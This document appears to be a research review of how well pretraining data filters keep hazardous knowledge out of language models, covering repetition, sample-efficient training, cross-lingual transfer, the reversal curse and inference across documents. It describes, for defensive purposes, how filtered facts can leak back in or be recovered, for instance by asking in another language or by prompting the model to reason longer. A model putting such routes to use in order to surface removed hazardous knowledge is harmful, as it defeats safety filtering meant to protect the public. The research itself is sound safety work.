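Developers may not want to deduplicate fully either, because people tend to copy good documents more often than bad ones. When Fang and colleagues removed near-duplicates before drawing a smaller training set, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on that set scored 28.5% on MMLU, compared with 42.2% for one trained on a random draw from the full dataset. Muennighoff and colleagues also found that deduplication did not improve their models' task performance, though they noted it might reduce memorization.

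Capping the number of times each document appears in training limits both duplicate copies and repeated passes. Fang and colleagues tested rules that set the number of copies of each document according to its quality. When good text was plentiful, showing each of the best documents once gave an average score of 46.1 across 22 tasks, and allowing up to four copies gave 46.0. When text was scarcer, allowing up to five copies of the best documents scored 41.2, only slightly better than showing each chosen document about three times (40.4). A low cap therefore seems to reduce scores little, if at all, but the researchers did not measure whether it reduced memorization.

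A developer could also set the cap by risk, so that documents the safety classifier scores as borderline appear only once, regardless of their quality. In the example with 40 leaked documents and ten passes, this would reduce the exposures from 400 back to 40 without discarding any harmless text, provided that all the leaked documents received borderline scores. Any that the classifier confidently labeled harmless would still be repeated.

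A second, more careful filter on the repeated text could catch some of those documents. The compute needed for filtering depends on the amount of distinct text, while the compute needed for training depends on the total including repeats, so a developer making ten passes can use ten times as much compute to check each document for the same share of the budget. If the second filter caught 90% of what the first one missed, 40 leaked documents would fall to 4, and 2,000 exposures to 200. But two classifiers trained on similar examples will tend to miss the same documents, and adding a second step did not help Chen and colleagues. No one seems to have published a test of a second filter aimed at repeated text.

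Repetition does give the developer a chance to correct filtering mistakes. If someone discovers a gap in the filter after the first pass, the developer can remove the leaked documents before the second. The model will have trained on them only once, and it may forget them, as the Hubble models forgot texts inserted early in training.

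## Models that learn from as little text as people do

Developers repeat scarce text because their models need so much of it. People need far less, and researchers are trying to build models that can learn from as little. Such a model might learn a dangerous fact from a single leaked document, but its training corpus could also be small enough for the developer to check in full.

### How large the gap is

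*Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) estimates that children hear 2 million to 7 million words a year. *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) gives a rate of 13,000 words a day, or about 4.7 million a year, which falls within that range. Over 18 years, the BabyLM estimate comes to 36 million to 126 million words, or about 47 million to 164 million tokens at 1.3 tokens per word. A corpus of 15 trillion tokens is about 90,000 to 320,000 times as large.

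These totals assume that the childhood rate continues into adulthood, so they may miss much of what a keen reader takes in later. Flapping Airplanes, a company that works on the problem, puts the figure higher, at "at most a few billion text tokens by adulthood", according to startups.gallery's *Flapping Airplanes*. Even if a person saw 3 billion tokens, the model's corpus would be 5,000 times as large.

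*Reading Without a Reader* (2026) treats the comparison with people as a rough illustration because children also learn through their senses, their bodies and conversation. Evolution may also have given them a head start with language. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) describes corpora of 10 million to 100 million words for testing whether models can learn grammar without such built-in knowledge, a question earlier studies had left open.

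Both objections are weaker for the knowledge that filters target. People don't inherit facts about pathogens, and a chemistry student learns mostly from text and teaching. Active learning is harder to dismiss, because a student chooses what to read, asks questions and practises, while a model in pretraining is trained on whatever text comes next. The comparison is also unfair to models in one respect, because a large model learns more subjects and languages than any person does.

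On grammar, models trained on little text have nearly matched models trained on far more. The BLiMP test pairs a grammatical sentence with an ungrammatical one and checks whether the model assigns the grammatical one a higher probability. *Reading Without a Reader* reports a score of 80.5% for a model with 410 million parameters trained on about 300 billion tokens. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) cites a score of 80.75% from a competition that limits training data to 100 million words.

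Knowledge seems to require more text than grammar does. *Baby Scale* (2026) found that models trained on transcripts of what individual children heard improved acceptably on grammar as the transcripts got longer. They improved less on word meaning and world knowledge than models trained on synthetic text did.

### The BabyLM Challenge

That competition, the BabyLM Challenge, has run since 2023. Its two main tracks limit the corpus to 100 million or 10 million words. The organizers provide a corpus of speech to children, film subtitles, children's stories and simple encyclopedia articles, but entrants can assemble their own.

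Since 2025, the rules have also limited the total text a model sees, usually to ten passes over the corpus. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) explains that children do not hear the same input hundreds of times, and that unlimited passes would favour groups with more computing power. Entrants can use a second model as a teacher, but its text counts towards the limit and they can't train on its output probabilities. The 2026 edition added a track that combines English, Dutch and Chinese.

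Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues report in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (2025) that the best entries changed the model's architecture or its training objective. Curriculum learning, which presents the text in a deliberate order, was the most popular approach but was less effective. The winners included a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each token, and a model trained by reinforcement learning on a teacher's feedback. According to *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026), the best entry on language tasks in the 10-million-word track learned by filling in hidden words, and adjusted which words it hid as training went on.

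Training with images or a teacher has helped less than the objections about senses and active learning might suggest. Choshen and colleagues report that no entry trained with images beat their baselines, and that no entry with a teacher beat the best models in the 100-million-word track. We can infer little about children from this, since captioned photographs are a poor substitute for living in the world.

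Charpentier and colleagues also concluded that models trained on so little text could not reliably learn from examples in the prompt. They cite research in which the mechanism for this appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. It would therefore be hard to use the prompt to teach such a model material that was filtered out of its training data, but a model trained on 100 billion tokens would be well past that range.

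Children also seem to get better at learning as they learn more. In *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, Frank (2026) compared how vocabulary grows with the amount of language heard or read. Children learned words faster and faster, while models got constant proportional returns from more data, even when trained on speech to children. If developers reproduced this acceleration in models, a model would need fewer leaked documents to learn the filtered material the more it already knew, so leaks late in training would become more dangerous.

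### Using compute to save text

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how good a model can get from a fixed amount of text if compute is unlimited. They expect text to become the bottleneck because web text grows by about 3% a year, while pretraining compute grows fourfold a year. Most of their experiments used 200 million tokens of web text. They measured a method's data efficiency by how many times more text the standard method would need to reach the same loss.

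The standard method is to train a larger model for more passes. Eventually the model overfits, fitting its training text so closely that its loss on new text rises. Kim and colleagues prevented this with weight decay about 30 times stronger than usual. Loss then fell steadily with the number of parameters N, in billions:

loss = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02.

An infinitely large model would therefore reach a loss of 3.43, compared with 3.75 for the standard method. The researchers improved on this with ensembles, which average the predictions of models trained from different random starting points. They estimated a loss of 3.17 for an ensemble of infinitely many infinitely large models.

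This would make the combined method 5.17 times as data-efficient as the standard one, and strong weight decay alone 2.29 times. Both figures are extrapolations. The best models that Kim and colleagues actually trained were an ensemble of five, which was 3.75 times as data-efficient, and a single model, which was 2.09 times.

An ensemble takes more compute to run than a single model, but distillation can reduce the amount needed. The researchers generated text from an ensemble of eight models, then trained a single model one-eighth the ensemble's total size on a mixture of that text and the original corpus. The smaller model kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement. Distillation would also give a developer a second chance to filter, because a classifier could check the generated text for anything the ensemble had learned from leaks.

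In a separate test, Kim and colleagues continued training an existing model on mathematical text. An ensemble trained on 4 billion tokens scored 40.6% on average, compared with 39.2% for a single model trained on all 73 billion. They describe this as a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency. Some of that gain came from smaller batches and repeated passes, which the 73-billion-token run did not use, so the gain over a well-tuned run would probably be smaller.

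### What 2026 added

Q Labs, a research company, runs a public competition called NanoGPT Slowrun. Entrants get 100 million tokens of web text and unlimited compute, and the lowest loss on new text wins. *NanoGPT Slowrun* (Q Labs, March 2026) reported that an ensemble with 18 billion parameters in total had matched a standard model trained on 1 billion tokens, ten times as much text.

By June, *q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026) had reported a 12.9-fold gain. Its method repeatedly raises and lowers the learning rate during a training run and saves a copy of the model each time the rate reaches its low point. After a warm-up, each new copy also learns to match the predictions of the one before it. The researchers then combine the copies, giving more weight to those that most improve the combined predictions on text kept out of training. The gain took 960 passes over the corpus, split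 among several runs. It isn't directly comparable with Kim and colleagues' 5.17, because the two groups measured against different baselines.

Other methods add synthetic text. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2026) reports that using Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to rephrase each web document 32 times raised data efficiency by a factor of 1.48. Instead using the model to insert explanations of how each part of a document leads to the next raised it by a factor of 1.80. But Llama was trained on a vastly larger corpus, so a developer who used such a model to expand a small, carefully checked corpus could bring dangerous knowledge back in.

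Some new methods save compute only when text is plentiful. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (2026) tested an alternative to the Transformer, the standard architecture for language models. The alternative nearly halved the compute a 60-million-parameter model needed when it had 400 distinct tokens of text per parameter, but it needed more compute than a Transformer when text was scarce.

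Investors have also put $180 million into Flapping Airplanes, a company founded in 2025, at a valuation of $1.5 billion, according to Harvard Statistics' *Asher Spector Featured in the Wall Street Journal* (February 2026).

It is unclear how far the published gains would carry over to large corpora. Kim and colleagues (2025) experimented with up to 1.6 billion tokens and predict that the gains will persist beyond that. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) found that using compute in place of text helps less as models and corpora grow. That result comes from repetition and paraphrasing in models of up to 600 million parameters, and ensembles might do better.

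Compute would limit the gains too. Mandal and colleagues' comparison ensemble, which reached the tenfold gain, had eight models, each with 1.8 billion parameters and trained for 32 passes. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, this took about 2.8 × 10^20 operations. Making both the models and the corpus a thousand times larger would take 2.8 × 10^26, roughly half Mohri and colleagues' figure for the largest current pretraining runs. If the tenfold gain held, the ensemble would do as well on 100 billion tokens as a standard model on 1 trillion, which is still only a fifteenth of 15 trillion.

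### If one leaked document were enough

These methods get more from each document partly by showing it to the model many times. In Mandal and colleagues' main experiment, each of two runs made 128 passes over the corpus, so the model would have trained on a leaked document 128 times in each run. The methods reduce the amount of text needed without enabling a model to learn from one reading.

Whether a filter works depends more on how many leaked documents a model needs to learn something than on how often the model reads them. But the gains described above are in average loss and benchmark scores, which do not measure how many documents it takes to learn a rare fact. Strong weight decay discourages a model from memorizing individual texts, so it might even make rare facts harder to learn.

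Suppose, though, that a future model could learn a fact from one reading of one document. A filter would then have to catch every document that states the fact. If the corpus contains H of them and the filter misses each one independently with probability m,

chance that none leaks = (1 − m)^H ≈ e^(−mH).

With 10,000 such documents and 99.99% recall, the filter would miss one on average, and the chance that it missed none would be only 37%. Raising that chance to 95% would require a recall of about 99.9995%. A model that learned like a human student would not always learn from one missed document, because students forget much of what they read only once. But a student who already knows the field can often learn a single fact from one reading, and a model trained on all the neighbouring science might too.

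### A corpus small enough to check

Greater sample efficiency would also let a developer train on less text and check it more carefully. The table compares the costs of checking 100 billion and 15 trillion tokens. The assumed prices are $0.10 per million tokens for a small model, $3 per million for a strong one, and $20 an hour for people, who are assumed to read 250 words a minute and work 2,000 hours a year.

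| Method of checking | 100 billion tokens | 15 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| A small model reads everything | $10,000 | $1.5 million |
| A strong model reads everything | $300,000 | $45 million |
| People read the 1% that a model flags | $1 million (26 person-years) | $154 million (3,850 person-years) |
| People read everything | $103 million (2,560 person-years) | $15.4 billion (385,000 person-years) |

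Every method of checking costs 150 times as much for the large corpus as for the small one. The largest developers could probably still afford to have a strong model read all of the large corpus, so the smaller size helps human review most. In a year, a team of 26 could read every flagged document in the small corpus. Reviewers who can recognize hazardous biology would cost much more than $20 an hour, and they would still miss whatever the model failed to flag.

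A small corpus isn't safe unless someone checks it. One person working full-time could read BabyLM's 100 million words in a little over three years. Yet Choshen and colleagues report that models trained on the corpus produced hate speech, and that later analysis found the corpus more toxic than the training data of larger models such as BERT. The organizers released a cleaned version for 2026.

The developer could also filter much more aggressively. Selecting 100 billion tokens from a pool of 15 trillion means discarding more than 99% of the text, so the developer could keep only documents that a classifier scored as very unlikely to be hazardous. Losing harmless text would do less damage to a sample-efficient model, as Rathi and Radford argue.

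### What decides between the two

The outcome depends on whether developers use greater sample efficiency to train on less text or to get a better model from the same text. Suppose one document in 100,000 states a dangerous fact and the average document has 1,250 tokens, about the same as in Kim and colleagues' web data. A current model needs 1,500 of these documents to learn the fact, and a model that is 150 times as sample-efficient needs 10. (The 1,500 is made up.)

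| Model and corpus | Documents stating the fact | Documents needed to learn it | Recall must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current model, 15 trillion tokens | 120,000 | 1,500 | 98.75% |
| Efficient model, 15 trillion tokens | 120,000 | 10 | 99.992% |
| Efficient model, 100 billion tokens | 800 | 10 | 98.75% |

If the developer keeps the large corpus, the filter can miss only 1/150 as many documents as before. If the developer instead shrinks the corpus in proportion to the gain in sample efficiency, the required recall stays the same, and filtering would become more reliable because the smaller corpus is easier to check.

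This assumes that the number of leaked documents determines what a model learns. If their frequency matters instead, as the experiments with invented facts suggest, shrinking the corpus at random leaves them just as frequent. The efficient model would then need a filter with 99.992% recall even on the small corpus. To achieve that, the developer would have to check documents better or choose sources that rarely mention the dangerous subject.

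A small corpus also limits what a model knows. A sample-efficient model may learn to reason well from 100 billion tokens, but it can't recall an obscure fact that the corpus leaves out. A search tool would let it look up such facts but could also return material that the filter removed, so a small corpus suits a specialized model better than a general assistant.

Developers have a commercial incentive to keep the large corpus. Both Kim et al. and Q Labs developed their methods to get more from all the available text. A developer with the same aim would apply these methods to the largest corpus it could assemble, which would make filtering harder.

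## Knowledge that crosses languages and formats

The exposure counts so far treat every statement of a fact as equally useful to the model. A filter may recognize a dangerous topic in English prose but miss it in a Persian article, a table or code. If the model can use what it learned from those sources in English, it could answer questions about a topic that the filter seemed to have removed.

GPT-2 is an early example of a model learning some of a language despite a filter. Radford, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, trained it on WebText, a collection of millions of web pages. OpenWebText2's *WebText Background* lists removing non-English pages as one of the steps in cleaning that collection. GPT-2 still learned some basic French, which Rathi and Radford mention, from phrases inside English pages. In cross-lingual transfer, by contrast, a model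 learns a fact from text in one language and can state it in another, even though none of its training text in the second language contained that fact.

### Facts documented in only one language

Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025), in *ECLeKTic*, tested transfer between languages with facts of local interest, such as which actor usually dubs Brad Pitt in German. They looked for Wikipedia articles that existed in only one of 12 languages. Google's Gemini model wrote questions from the articles, and human annotators checked the questions and their translations. The tested models had to answer the remaining 384 questions from memory in each of the 12 languages.

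The transfer score is the share of the facts a model gets right in the source language that it also gets right in another language. The table gives percentages, and the first column is the second divided by the third.

| Model | Right in the source language | Right in both languages | Transfer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 64 | 41.6 | 65.0 |
| GPT-4o | 58 | 38.8 | 67.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57 | 34.4 | 60.8 |
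| Gemma 2 9B | 22 | 8.7 | 40.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 12 | 2.8 | 23.5 |
| Olmo 2 7B | 9 | 1.6 | 17.2 |

The strongest models knew more of the facts and transferred a larger share of what they knew. To isolate the effect of size, Goldman and colleagues tested seven versions of Qwen 2.5. The transfer score rose quickly up to 14 billion parameters, but a fivefold increase beyond that added only about 7 points. The share of facts the models got right in both languages kept rising, mostly because the larger versions knew more facts in the source language.

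Transfer also depended on the pair of languages. Gemini 2.0 Pro transferred all the facts it could recall in German to Indonesian, but only 23.5% of those it could recall in Portuguese to Japanese. German and Indonesian are unrelated but share the Latin alphabet. Naming the source language in the prompt raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's transfer score from 62.3% to 70.0%, so the model had stored some facts that it didn't recall without that hint.

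These scores may overstate transfer. A fact with no article in the Japanese Wikipedia may still appear elsewhere on the Japanese web, and a model could have learned it there.

Two studies from 2026 used the same questions with newer models. In *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts*, Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026) tested five open-weight models that reason before answering, the largest with 235 billion parameters. After adjusting for how well each model reads each language, they found that asking in a language with the same script as the source language raised the chance of a correct answer by 12 percentage points. Asking in the source language gave no significant further advantage. On this evidence, a fact learned in Spanish is about as accessible in Indonesian as in Spanish, if the model reads both equally well.

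Part of the difficulty is matching names across scripts. When the researchers supplied the key name in its original spelling, accuracy rose by 2.1 points on questions that crossed scripts and by 0.5 on the rest. Technical knowledge may therefore transfer between languages more easily than local trivia, because chemical formulas and Latin species names usually look the same in Russian, Chinese and English papers.

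*Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (Diskind, Trainin et al., 2026) showed that models could recall more of these facts by changing the language they reasoned in. Reasoning in the language of the question raised accuracy by 6 points, and reasoning in English raised it by 9. Letting the model consider where the fact came from and then choose a language raised it by 15. The researchers did not change the weights or give the models a search tool, so the knowledge was already in the weights.

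### Deleting a fact from one language

The ECLeKTic researchers could not control what the models were trained on. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (Oji, Braun and colleagues, 2026) came much closer to testing filtering. The researchers took a 572-million-parameter model already trained on English and trained it further on 60 billion tokens of Persian. For some versions, they first removed text about the subjects of 500 facts from the Persian corpus but left the English unchanged.

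The model then had to fill a gap in a Persian sentence by choosing among five candidates. The wrong candidates were similar to the correct answer, such as other large cities in the same country, so guessing from the sound of a name helped little.

| Training | Accuracy in Persian (%) |
|---|---|
| English only | 26.0 |
| Persian only, nothing removed | 35.0 |
| English, then Persian with nothing removed | 46.6 |
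| English, then Persian without sentences containing both the subject and the answer | 40.0 |
| English, then Persian without any sentence mentioning the subject | 32.4 |
| English, then Persian without a similar amount of unrelated text | 47.2 |

Removing every mention of the subjects eliminated about two thirds of the gain from Persian training over the English-only score. Transfer accounts for at most the remaining 6.4 points, some of which may come from better guessing by a model that now reads Persian. Some transfer did take place, though. The model was right in Persian on 39.9% of the facts it knew in English and on 24.4% of those it didn't know in English. For the English-only model, the two figures were almost equal.

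Removing only the sentences that paired a subject with its answer was much less effective. Oji and colleagues suspect that the model inferred the association from neighbouring sentences. A filter that deletes explicit statements of a fact may fail in the same way within a single language.

Transfer was strongest for famous subjects. Of the facts that the model knew in English, it answered 46% to 51% correctly in Persian when the subject had 100,000 to 10 million English mentions, and almost none when the subject had fewer than 1,000. Hazardous facts are mostly obscure, so this result favours filtering. But the model was small, and Oji and colleagues do not know whether a larger one would do the same.

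The experiment also tested transfer in the less worrying direction. A developer is more likely to filter English well and miss text in other languages, so the leaked facts would have to transfer into English. Goldman and colleagues found that transfer depends on direction, with Gemini 2.0 Pro's average transfer score at 78.6% from Hindi to other languages but only 59.6% into Hindi.

### Shared representations

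A language model converts each piece of text into long lists of numbers called internal representations. If its representation of a city is nearly the same in English and Japanese text, anything it learns about the city in one language is available in the other. If the two representations are very different, the model has to learn facts about the city separately in each language.

Models trained separately on different languages seem to develop similar representations. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) compared models that were each trained on a single language. Rotating one model's representation space, without stretching it, aligned it with another's well enough to transfer facts. When the researchers took the English model's representation of a country, rotated it and inserted it into a model for another language, the second model tended to name that country's capital.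 The most likely reason is that texts in all languages describe the same world. A single model trained on many languages still has to learn to align them, but it can use the structure they share.

It is less clear that sharing keeps growing with scale. Bandarkar and colleagues cite several studies suggesting that larger models develop representations that depend less on language, but did not test this themselves. They call it surprising that the script barrier persists in such large models. The Qwen 2.5 results are consistent with sharing growing more slowly beyond 14 billion parameters, though transfer scores measure sharing only indirectly.

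### Facts that a model stores but cannot retrieve

Even within one language, a model may be unable to use a fact when the question presents it in a different form from the training text. In the "reversal curse", a model that has learned "A is B" fails to infer "B is A". Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) identified the problem in *The Reversal Curse* by fine-tuning models on sentences about invented celebrities, for example that a named woman directed a certain film. According to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), a model asked who had directed the film was no more likely to give her name than any other. This could matter when a leaked document states that a named compound has some property and the user wants to know which compound has it.

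Whether a model can answer questions about a fact depends on how varied the fact's wording was in training, as well as on its direction. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on biographies of invented people. When each person had one fixed biography, the models could recite it but answered only 9.7% of questions about it correctly. With five versions of each biography, in varied wording and sentence order, accuracy rose to 96.6%. A larger model and more than a thousand passes over the fixed biographies did not solve the problem.

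Allen-Zhu and Li found the reason by examining the models' internal activity. A model trained on fixed biographies had learned to predict the employer from everything that came before it, including the birthday and the university, so the name alone was not enough to produce the employer. Varied biographies made the model link each detail directly to the name.

Translation works as a kind of rewording. Allen-Zhu and Li report in a footnote that adding French translations of the fixed biographies raised accuracy to about 40%. A French copy of a leaked document could therefore make the English original easier to retrieve, even if the model can seldom use in English what it learned only in French.

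A model may be able to do more than recite a dangerous fact that appears in only one leaked document. In another of their experiments, they added five varied biographies for each of 100,000 other people and left the original biographies unchanged. Accuracy on the original people rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. The model had apparently learned from the added people how to store such facts, and it applied this to everyone. Adding text from Wikipedia and books instead did not help, so the extra text had to be similar in form. Permitted papers on harmless microbes are similar in form to papers on dangerous ones, so they could help a model in the same way.

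### Whether newer models have overcome these failures

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it after reading the text before it in the original article, and as known only if the model could also answer differently worded questions about it in both directions.

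GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall about a quarter to a third of them when they answered without reasoning, and 11% or 12% when they reasoned first. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of stored facts on direct questions and 74% on reversed ones, a gap that reasoning narrowed from 9 points to 2. Rewording the questions made no significant difference for any model.

Size alone helped models store facts more than recall them. Between the 1-billion and 27-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 3, the share of facts the model had not stored fell from 85% to 23%, but the share it had stored and could not recall grew, reaching 40% when the model answered without reasoning.

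The reversal curse is therefore much weaker in these models than in the original experiment, but the comparison is not fair. Facts from Wikipedia usually appear on the web in many wordings and in both directions, whereas the facts about each invented celebrity appeared in only one direction. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) argues that the problem persists even after training on trillions of tokens, because most facts are rare. GPT-5 might still fail to reverse a fact that appeared in a few leaked documents.

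Changes to training can also reduce the problem. Golovneva and colleagues trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, and the models became far better at answering reversed questions. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model with a different training objective, scored about 80% on a reversal test where Llama scored 0%. Such methods would also make it easier for models to use facts that leak through a filter.

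These results make filtered models harder to test. When GPT-5 and similar models reasoned before answering, they recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly. A filtered model that fails a quick multiple-choice test could likewise hold leaked facts that it would recall with longer reasoning. Models also recognize answers more easily than they recall them. In Calderon and colleagues' multiple-choice tests, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones, so a user who already has a list of candidates may only need the model to recognize the right one.

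### How much transfer adds to exposure

Transfer can be added to the earlier count of exposures by giving leaked documents in another language a weight t, between 0 (no use) and 1 (as good as a document in the language of the question):

effective exposures = leaks in the language of the question + t × leaks in the other language.

Suppose 10,000 English documents and 2,000 Persian ones state a dangerous fact, and the filter catches 99% of the English documents but only half of the Persian ones. It then misses 100 English documents and 1,000 Persian ones.

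| Weight of a leak in the other language | Effective exposures, question in English | Effective exposures, question in Persian |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.2 | 300 | 1,020 |
| 0.5 | 600 | 1,050 |
| 1 | 1,100 | 1,100 |

Even a weight of 0.2 triples the number of exposures that contribute to an English answer. If the model needs 250 exposures to learn a fact, that increase is enough for it to learn one it would not have learned from the English leaks alone.

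None of these experiments measured the weight, but Oji and colleagues' figures allow a crude estimate. Their globally known subjects, which account for most of the facts, had a median of 196,000 mentions in the English corpus and 35,000 in the Persian one. The model whose training data mentioned the subjects only in English scored 32.4% in Persian, and the model trained only on Persian scored 35.0%. The English mentions were more than five times as numerous but led to slightly lower accuracy, which suggests a weight below 0.2. This estimate could be far off, because the two models differed in other ways and accuracy does not rise in proportion to mentions. For a large model and two languages with the same script, the transfer scores suggest a much higher weight.

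A low weight protects less than it seems to, because a user can ask the question in Persian and translate the answer. The last column hardly depends on the weight. Poor transfer hides leaked knowledge from people who ask in the wrong language, but Diskind and colleagues' models could often find the right language themselves. A developer should judge a filter by the language where it leaks most, and test the filtered model in that language too.

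The same reasoning should apply to tables, code and images, but these experiments tested only facts written as sentences, so they give no weight for other formats. Allen-Zhu and Li's results suggest that tables may transfer poorly on their own. A table lists its entries in a fixed order, much like the fixed biographies. The only detail models could often retrieve from those was the birth date, which came right after the name, and accuracy was just 33%. A researcher could test this by putting invented facts only in tables or code and then asking a model about them in prose.

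## Inferring facts that no training document states

Transfer between languages requires at least one document that states the fact. A more capable model might not need such a document if it can infer the fact from text that the filter lets through. *Connecting the Dots* reports the clearest experiment on this kind of inference.

### Naming a city from its distances

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, on statements about Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos, with each city's name replaced by a made-up one such as "City 50337". Each training document gave the distance or direction between one of these cities and a known city, for example that City 50337 is 16,900 km from Sydney. They used only known cities at least 2,000 km away, because a very near neighbour would almost give the answer away. They also added noise to the distances so that the model could not match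 them to memorized figures.

One such document only places the city somewhere on a huge circle around Sydney. A distance from another known city narrows this to the two points where the circles cross, and a third distance usually determines which of the two is correct. To name the city, the model has to combine several documents with the geography it learned in pretraining.

Each model trained once on 5,045 documents per city. The researchers then asked it which city "City 50337" was, which country it was in and what people ate there. The prompt contained no distances, the model had never trained on similar questions, and it had to answer without writing out any reasoning. Across ten fine-tuned models, GPT-3.5 named the right city 56% of the time. Guessing at random among the five cities would have been right 20% of the time. Given a choice of dishes from the right country and its neighbours,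 GPT-3.5 gave the correct dish an average probability of 57%.

*Connecting the Dots* calls this *inductive* out-of-context reasoning. A hidden fact z influences many training documents, though none states it. After training, the researcher asks the model questions in a different form, which it can answer only if it has learned z.

The fine-tuned models probably identified the city during training, rather than memorizing the distances and working out the city only when asked. To check this, the researchers put up to 200 of the documents in the prompt of a GPT-3.5 model that had not trained on them. It did much worse than the fine-tuned models and essentially failed to identify the cities, which suggests that GPT-3.5 was bad at working out the city when asked.

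### Coins, functions and hidden variables

Four other tasks tested whether the ability extends beyond geography. The results in the table are for GPT-3.5.

| Task | What the training documents contain | What the model has to infer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | Single flips of a named coin | How biased the coin is | Low accuracy, but the probabilities separated a bias of 0.7 from one of 0.8 in 22 of 24 models |
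| Functions | One input and output of a named function | The formula | Correct for most simple formulas, weak on more complex ones |
| Mixture of functions | Three inputs and outputs of a function, with no name | Which two functions produced the data | Poor, but better than the baseline |
| Parity | Whether the sum of several hidden variables, each 0 or 1, is odd or even | The value of each variable | 80% probability on the correct values, where guessing gives 50% |

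The coin task shows how much evidence a model can combine. Telling a bias of 0.7 from one of 0.8 with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips, so a few documents could not have given the answer. In the functions task, the models could also find a function's input from its output, although they had only seen the input first in training. The reversal curse did not apply, probably because the models could already invert simple arithmetic.

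The models were much worse at combining two things they had inferred. When asked for the result of applying one learned function after another, they beat the baseline by only 6 points.

These tasks differ from the problem facing a developer in an important way, because GPT-3.5 already knew about Paris and training only had to connect a new label to it. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) supports this reading. In several tasks of this kind, fine-tuning often had roughly the same effect as adding a single steering vector, a fixed adjustment to the model's internal activity. Such a simple adjustment could point a model towards a concept it already has, but seems unlikely to supply a laboratory method it has never encountered. The data were also unusually helpful, since thousands of documents in a uniform format concerned the same few unknowns, whereas clues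 in a pretraining corpus would be scattered among billions of irrelevant pages. The researchers themselves thought it unlikely that the models of 2024 could do this with knowledge that matters for safety.

An inferred fact may also be wrong. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, argue that correct and made-up inferences come from the same mechanism, in which models learn from few examples to associate two concepts, whether or not the two are related. GPT-3.5 failed to name the right city 44% of the time, and someone relying on such answers could not easily tell which ones to trust. This unreliability gives some protection against dangerous laboratory work, where a wrong step wastes weeks.

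### Combining two facts

Another kind of inference combines two facts that the corpus states in separate documents. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, invented 693 pairs of such facts, for example that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. They fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B Instruct and GPT-4o, on 30 wordings of each fact. For 450 of the pairs, the training data also included questions that combined the two facts, so that the models could learn to do this. They tested the models on the other 243 pairs, with questions such as which city Russ's spouse was born in.

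The four models usually got the answer right when they wrote out their steps, but none did better than chance when they had to answer directly, even though they had learned both facts.

The order in which a model stores facts does not fully explain the failure. Order can matter because information passes through a network's layers in one direction, so a model that looks up Hay's birthplace in an early layer and Russ's marriage in a later one cannot chain them. But if order were the only problem, the facts would be in the right order by chance for about half the questions, and the model should have answered those correctly. Balesni and colleagues also trained the marriages into Llama's early layers and the birthplaces into its later ones, and the model still failed.

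Llama did much better when one of the two facts came from its pretraining. For instance, the researchers trained it on the fact that an invented person's favourite programming language was Scala, then asked who had created that person's favourite language. It answered about 20% of such questions correctly without writing out intermediate steps. It had learned only about 65% of the real facts involved, so its score was nearly a third of what it could have achieved by combining facts perfectly. The food question about City 50337 also required the model to combine a newly learned identity with what it had learned earlier about French cooking.

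Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for both results in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*. They trained a small eight-layer model from scratch on artificial facts. The model learned to answer new two-step questions if the fact needed for the second step had already appeared in other two-step questions. If it had seen that fact only by itself, it failed no matter how long it trained. Whether the fact needed for the first step had appeared in other two-step questions mattered less.

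This happens because of how a model learns a single fact. When a document states where Hay was born, the early layers can go straight from the name in the text to the city, and the later layers only have to turn the result into a word. The two-step question doesn't include Hay's name, so the name is represented only by internal activity halfway through the network, and the later layers have never learned to look anything up from that activity. A real fact about Scala doesn't have this problem, probably because pretraining text uses it in many combinations.

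If large models work the same way, how well a model can use a leaked fact depends on where the fact comes in the reasoning. A leaked note that a code name refers to a common solvent would connect the code name to everything the model knows about that solvent. The model would have more trouble recalling a leaked property of an obscure compound when a question describes the compound without naming it.

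*Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (Karmim, Martí and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test in ordinary English with 100,000 invented people, each of whom had a friend and an enemy. The pretraining text included a separate biography of each person. For one group, it also combined facts, for example by giving the birthday of someone's friend. After fine-tuning on two-step questions, the best models correctly answered over 75% of new ones about people in this group. They correctly answered only 1% or 2% about people who had only biographies, even when they got 97% of single-fact questions right. The researchers tried nine ways of writing the combined text, and none helped with the second group. The models had learned to combine facts about particular people but had not learned a general skill that they could apply to others.

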